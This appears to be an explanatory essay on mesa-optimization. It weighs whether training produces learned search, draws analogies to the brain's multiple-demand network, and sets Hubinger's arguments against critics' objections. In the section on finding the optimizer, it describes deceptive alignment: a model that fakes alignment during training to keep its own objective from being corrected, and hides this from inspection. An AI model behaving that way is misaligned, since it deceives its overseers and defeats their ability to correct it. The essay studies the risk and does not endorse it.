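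Hubinger and colleagues also base an argument for search on description length. Listing every turn in a long maze takes more information than describing a general method for solving mazes. Training that favors short descriptions might therefore produce the method, even if the network trains on only one maze. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum post, argues that this reasoning fits modern training badly because engineers fix the amount of computation a network can use, training does not strongly favor short descriptions, and search uses a lot of computation and memory.

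In an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger accepted part of this objection. He compared a table of stored answers, which is huge but fast, with a search, which is compact but slow, and agreed that pressure for quick answers makes search less likely. The objection is weaker for reasoning models, which can write more tokens for harder problems and consult what they have written. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) predicted that an ability to save and recall intermediate results would make search more likely.

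### From varied tasks to a general system

Anyone who uses the brain to predict what trained networks will be like has to make four inferences, each of which needs its own evidence: that varied tasks produce a general system, that this system is an optimizer, that it has a single objective, and that researchers could find and inspect it.

The human brain directly supports the idea that varied tasks lead to both general and specialized systems. People face extremely varied tasks, and alongside their specialized systems they have the multiple-demand (MD) network, which responds to most kinds of difficulty. The incomplete-sharing example also ends with both. However, all human brains come from one evolutionary lineage, and nobody knows whether the MD network exists because tasks are varied or for some other reason. Artificial networks trained on many tasks have so far shown specialized and shared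 components, but the studies were not designed to detect a system that responds to difficulty.

The formula also leaves out whether training can produce a search procedure at all. Gradient descent changes weights in small steps that each have to lower the loss. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability, and note that a large part of a search procedure might have to be in place before it brings any benefit. For instance, a part that proposes actions is useless without one that compares them. Evolution also works in small steps and did produce brains that plan, but gradient descent starts from a different point and makes different kinds of changes.

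If training on varied tasks does favor general search, developers could reduce the pressure toward it by training many narrow systems instead of one broad one, as the paper suggests. But the number of tasks is a poor measure of how narrow a system is, because a model trained on a thousand similar tasks may face less pressure toward search than one trained on fifty unrelated ones.

### From a general system to an optimizer

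People search at least some of the time. Hubinger told AXRP that searching before every movement would take far too much computation, but that people clearly consider several strategies and choose among them when a decision matters. Experiments with unfamiliar board games fit this view, since a computer model that simulates a few possible continuations, without looking deeply ahead, closely matches how people judge and play them.

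None of this shows that the MD network is the optimizer. It might be one if it solves problems by testing candidates, but if it assembles or routes the work of other regions, it doesn't compare options itself. When someone chooses a holiday, for example, regions linked to memory could supply imagined destinations, the orbitofrontal cortex could register how appealing each one is, and the MD network could only keep the comparison on track. The person would then be searching for the best option, even though no single region was doing so.

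The definition of a mesa-optimizer applies to the whole network, so a language model could be an optimizer even if it had no counterpart of the MD network. A commenter thought that the paper blurred the distinction between being an optimizer and containing one. On this view, a model that uses the same machinery to predict other people and to plan for itself contains an optimizer and controls its use. On the AXRP podcast, Hubinger discussed a similar case, in which a person plans a year and later plans moves in a game of Go. He said that this is one optimizer aiming at different things at different times, because the person probably uses the same machinery for both.

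Good performance may not require search. The critic of the formula argued that a large enough collection of learned rules of thumb could reach any level of skill in realistic tasks. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, normally combines a network with a built-in search. One of the paper's authors believed that without this search it would still play chess at about the level of an International Master, well below its full strength, but suspected that the network itself does some searching.

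Another commenter invented a game that seems to defeat rules of thumb. It starts with a random string of characters. Ten times in a row, the player adds an A or a B, and a computer replaces the result with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code with no visible relation to the original. The player wins if the final code begins with a 1. The scrambling leaves no pattern that would favor any of the 1,024 possible sequences of choices, so the obvious way to win is to try them. The critic replied that the claim covered only realistic tasks, but could not define the term, and later wondered whether a neural network might learn to play even this game with some success. Few human problems are this patternless, so the game shows that some tasks need search but not how common they are.

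Hubinger and colleagues also describe a way for a model to learn search that does not depend on varied tasks. People often act as optimizers, so a model that predicts people, as language models do when they learn from human text, has to reason about optimization and might reuse the same machinery to optimize. One reader tested this argument by replacing "optimization" with "photosynthesis". A system that can reason about photosynthesis cannot use that reasoning to photosynthesize, although the claim looks more plausible for arithmetic. People reason about other minds mostly with the theory-of-mind network, which is largely separate from the MD network, so predicting someone's plans does not have to rely on the regions that control one's own task. But planning may also draw on regions outside the MD network, so predicting plans and making them could still share machinery.

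### A single objective

The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches according to an objective it represents explicitly. The critic doubted that people have such an objective. Most people never ask what their ultimate goal is, and those who do tend to be unsure. People also seem to change objectives, as when someone who wanted a family decides to devote their life to public service because it is more fulfilling. The critic expected trained systems to be similar, with broad abilities that work in new situations but no single objective separate from those abilities.

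A different participant asked whether this mixed arrangement would be much more efficient than a system with two clean parts, an objective and a set of abilities. If not, researchers could push for the clean version and then check its objective. The participant worried about systems as messy as people, since a person who isn't very strategic can read something on the internet and decide to become strategic. The critic suspected that the mixed arrangement is more efficient, mainly because humans and animals have it, but thought machine learning might well produce something cleaner than evolution did. The critic also found it plausible that messy optimizers would be either more dangerous or safer.

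The example of the family and public service does not quite prove the critic's point. If the person changed course because public service was more fulfilling, fulfillment may have been the objective throughout, and only the plan changed. An objective can have many ingredients and still be one objective if something weighs them against each other. But "fulfillment" may just be a word for whatever a person ends up choosing, in which case it predicts nothing. Researchers can test whether a person has a single objective only if they can identify a stable quantity in the brain that predicts choices across very different decisions.

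Hubinger and colleagues explain why evolution would have given people several simple aims instead of the single aim of spreading their genes. Someone with only that aim would have to work out from scratch that food, friends and avoiding pain serve it. A child would have to reason that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A built-in dislike of pain saves that computation. By this argument, a trained optimizer would often pursue convenient stand-ins for the training objective, and could have many of them in complex environments.

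The MD network probably doesn't store people's lasting objectives. In the experiments, its activity follows the task the researcher has just set, such as remembering eight locations or naming the color of a word. Any goal it represents is that of the current task, and a new instruction can replace it within seconds. Patients with goal neglect can sometimes repeat a rule correctly while breaking it, so a person can know a goal without acting on it. Both findings fit a system that applies goals from elsewhere better than one with its own objective.

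A system can also appear to have one objective when it has none. Hubinger gave AXRP the example of OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. Its behavior clearly aimed at winning, but he guessed that inside it was mostly a collection of rules of thumb that training had selected because they led to wins. Such a system can still go wrong in new surroundings. If every door in training is red, a network that never searches could simply learn to move toward red, and it too would end up at the red furniture.

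According to AI Impacts, a research organization that studies the future of AI, Rohin Shah doubted that future systems would split into an objective function and a model of the world. Yet he put the chance of a mesa-optimizer at about 70% if general AI arrives within two decades by essentially current methods. These views are compatible only if "mesa-optimizer" includes systems whose aims and abilities are mixed together, a looser meaning than the 2019 definition gives.

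### Finding the optimizer and reading its objective

Brain research gives some reason for optimism about locating a learned optimizer inside a network. A short scan can find the multiple-demand (MD) regions in one person, and engineers can examine an artificial network far more closely than a brain. Hubinger thinks they will have to look inside, because a model's behavior in training may not reveal its objective, as in the maze with red doors.

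Locating a system is much easier than determining its objective. Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, described a badly written maze-solving program in which a variable named "my_utility" holds the length of the path, which suggests that the program looks for the longest path. But another variable, "my_maximizer", holds a function that minimizes, so the program finds the shortest one. Hubinger answered that the real objective is the opposite of what the names suggest, and that an inspector who could see only the names would get it backward. Localizers can mislead in a similar way, as they did when Jamaa and colleagues looked for a demand system in language models.

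If a model's search process is spread across the whole network, there may be no single place to find it. Brain scans have a similar limit, since they show that MD regions carry information about the current rule but not what, if anything, those regions maximize. Artificial networks also raise a problem that face and MD regions do not. Hubinger and colleagues consider *deceptive alignment*, in which a model whose objective differs from the training objective behaves as training rewards only to keep its own objective from being changed. Inspecting such a model might require tools that are better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them.

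Engineers could instead build the search themselves and train only the part that scores the options. They would then know where the objective is, which nobody knows for the brain. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to remove some sources of misalignment, but the trained part would still score options unreliably in situations unlike those in training.

### Search where the task is new

One example in the exchange about rules of thumb was a child learning logic puzzles. When she starts a new game, she tries moves at random on the board and backtracks when they fail, while her parent often does this mentally. Gradually she recognizes solutions earlier, and sometimes she sees the answer to a new level at once. When the puzzles get harder or change in kind, her intuition fails and she goes back to trial and error. The parent saw this as clear evidence that people learn by searching. The critic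 agreed that it looks like search, but only because the child knows the rules and can foresee what each move will do. In most of life, people have no such reliable model of consequences and need some other method.

Practice replaced the child's slow, deliberate work with a trained response, as it did for people in the letter experiments, although checking a list is simpler than trying out moves. Hubinger suggested on AXRP that people may mostly follow rules of thumb and revise them through occasional careful planning. On that view, a person carrying out a plan is still an optimizer, even while doing little or no search.

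The formula also simplifies how training works in practice. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training aims for the best guaranteed performance in every situation, so a rare situation counts as much as a common one. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, so a situation that makes up a tenth of the examples counts a hundred times as much as one that makes up a thousandth. Training should therefore tune the network for common situations and leave search, if it develops at all, for rare ones. A penalty on computation time would strengthen this tendency because it favors working out answers in advance. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the same penalty could make any optimizer that arises more likely to pursue a stand-in for the training objective, since stand-ins take less computation.

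Throughout their lives, people develop skills for problems they once had to solve by search. A child, for example, needs less trial and error with each puzzle she solves. A language model with frozen weights starts every conversation from the same weights, so if it had to search for a solution the first time it met a kind of puzzle, it will probably still have to search in the thousandth conversation.
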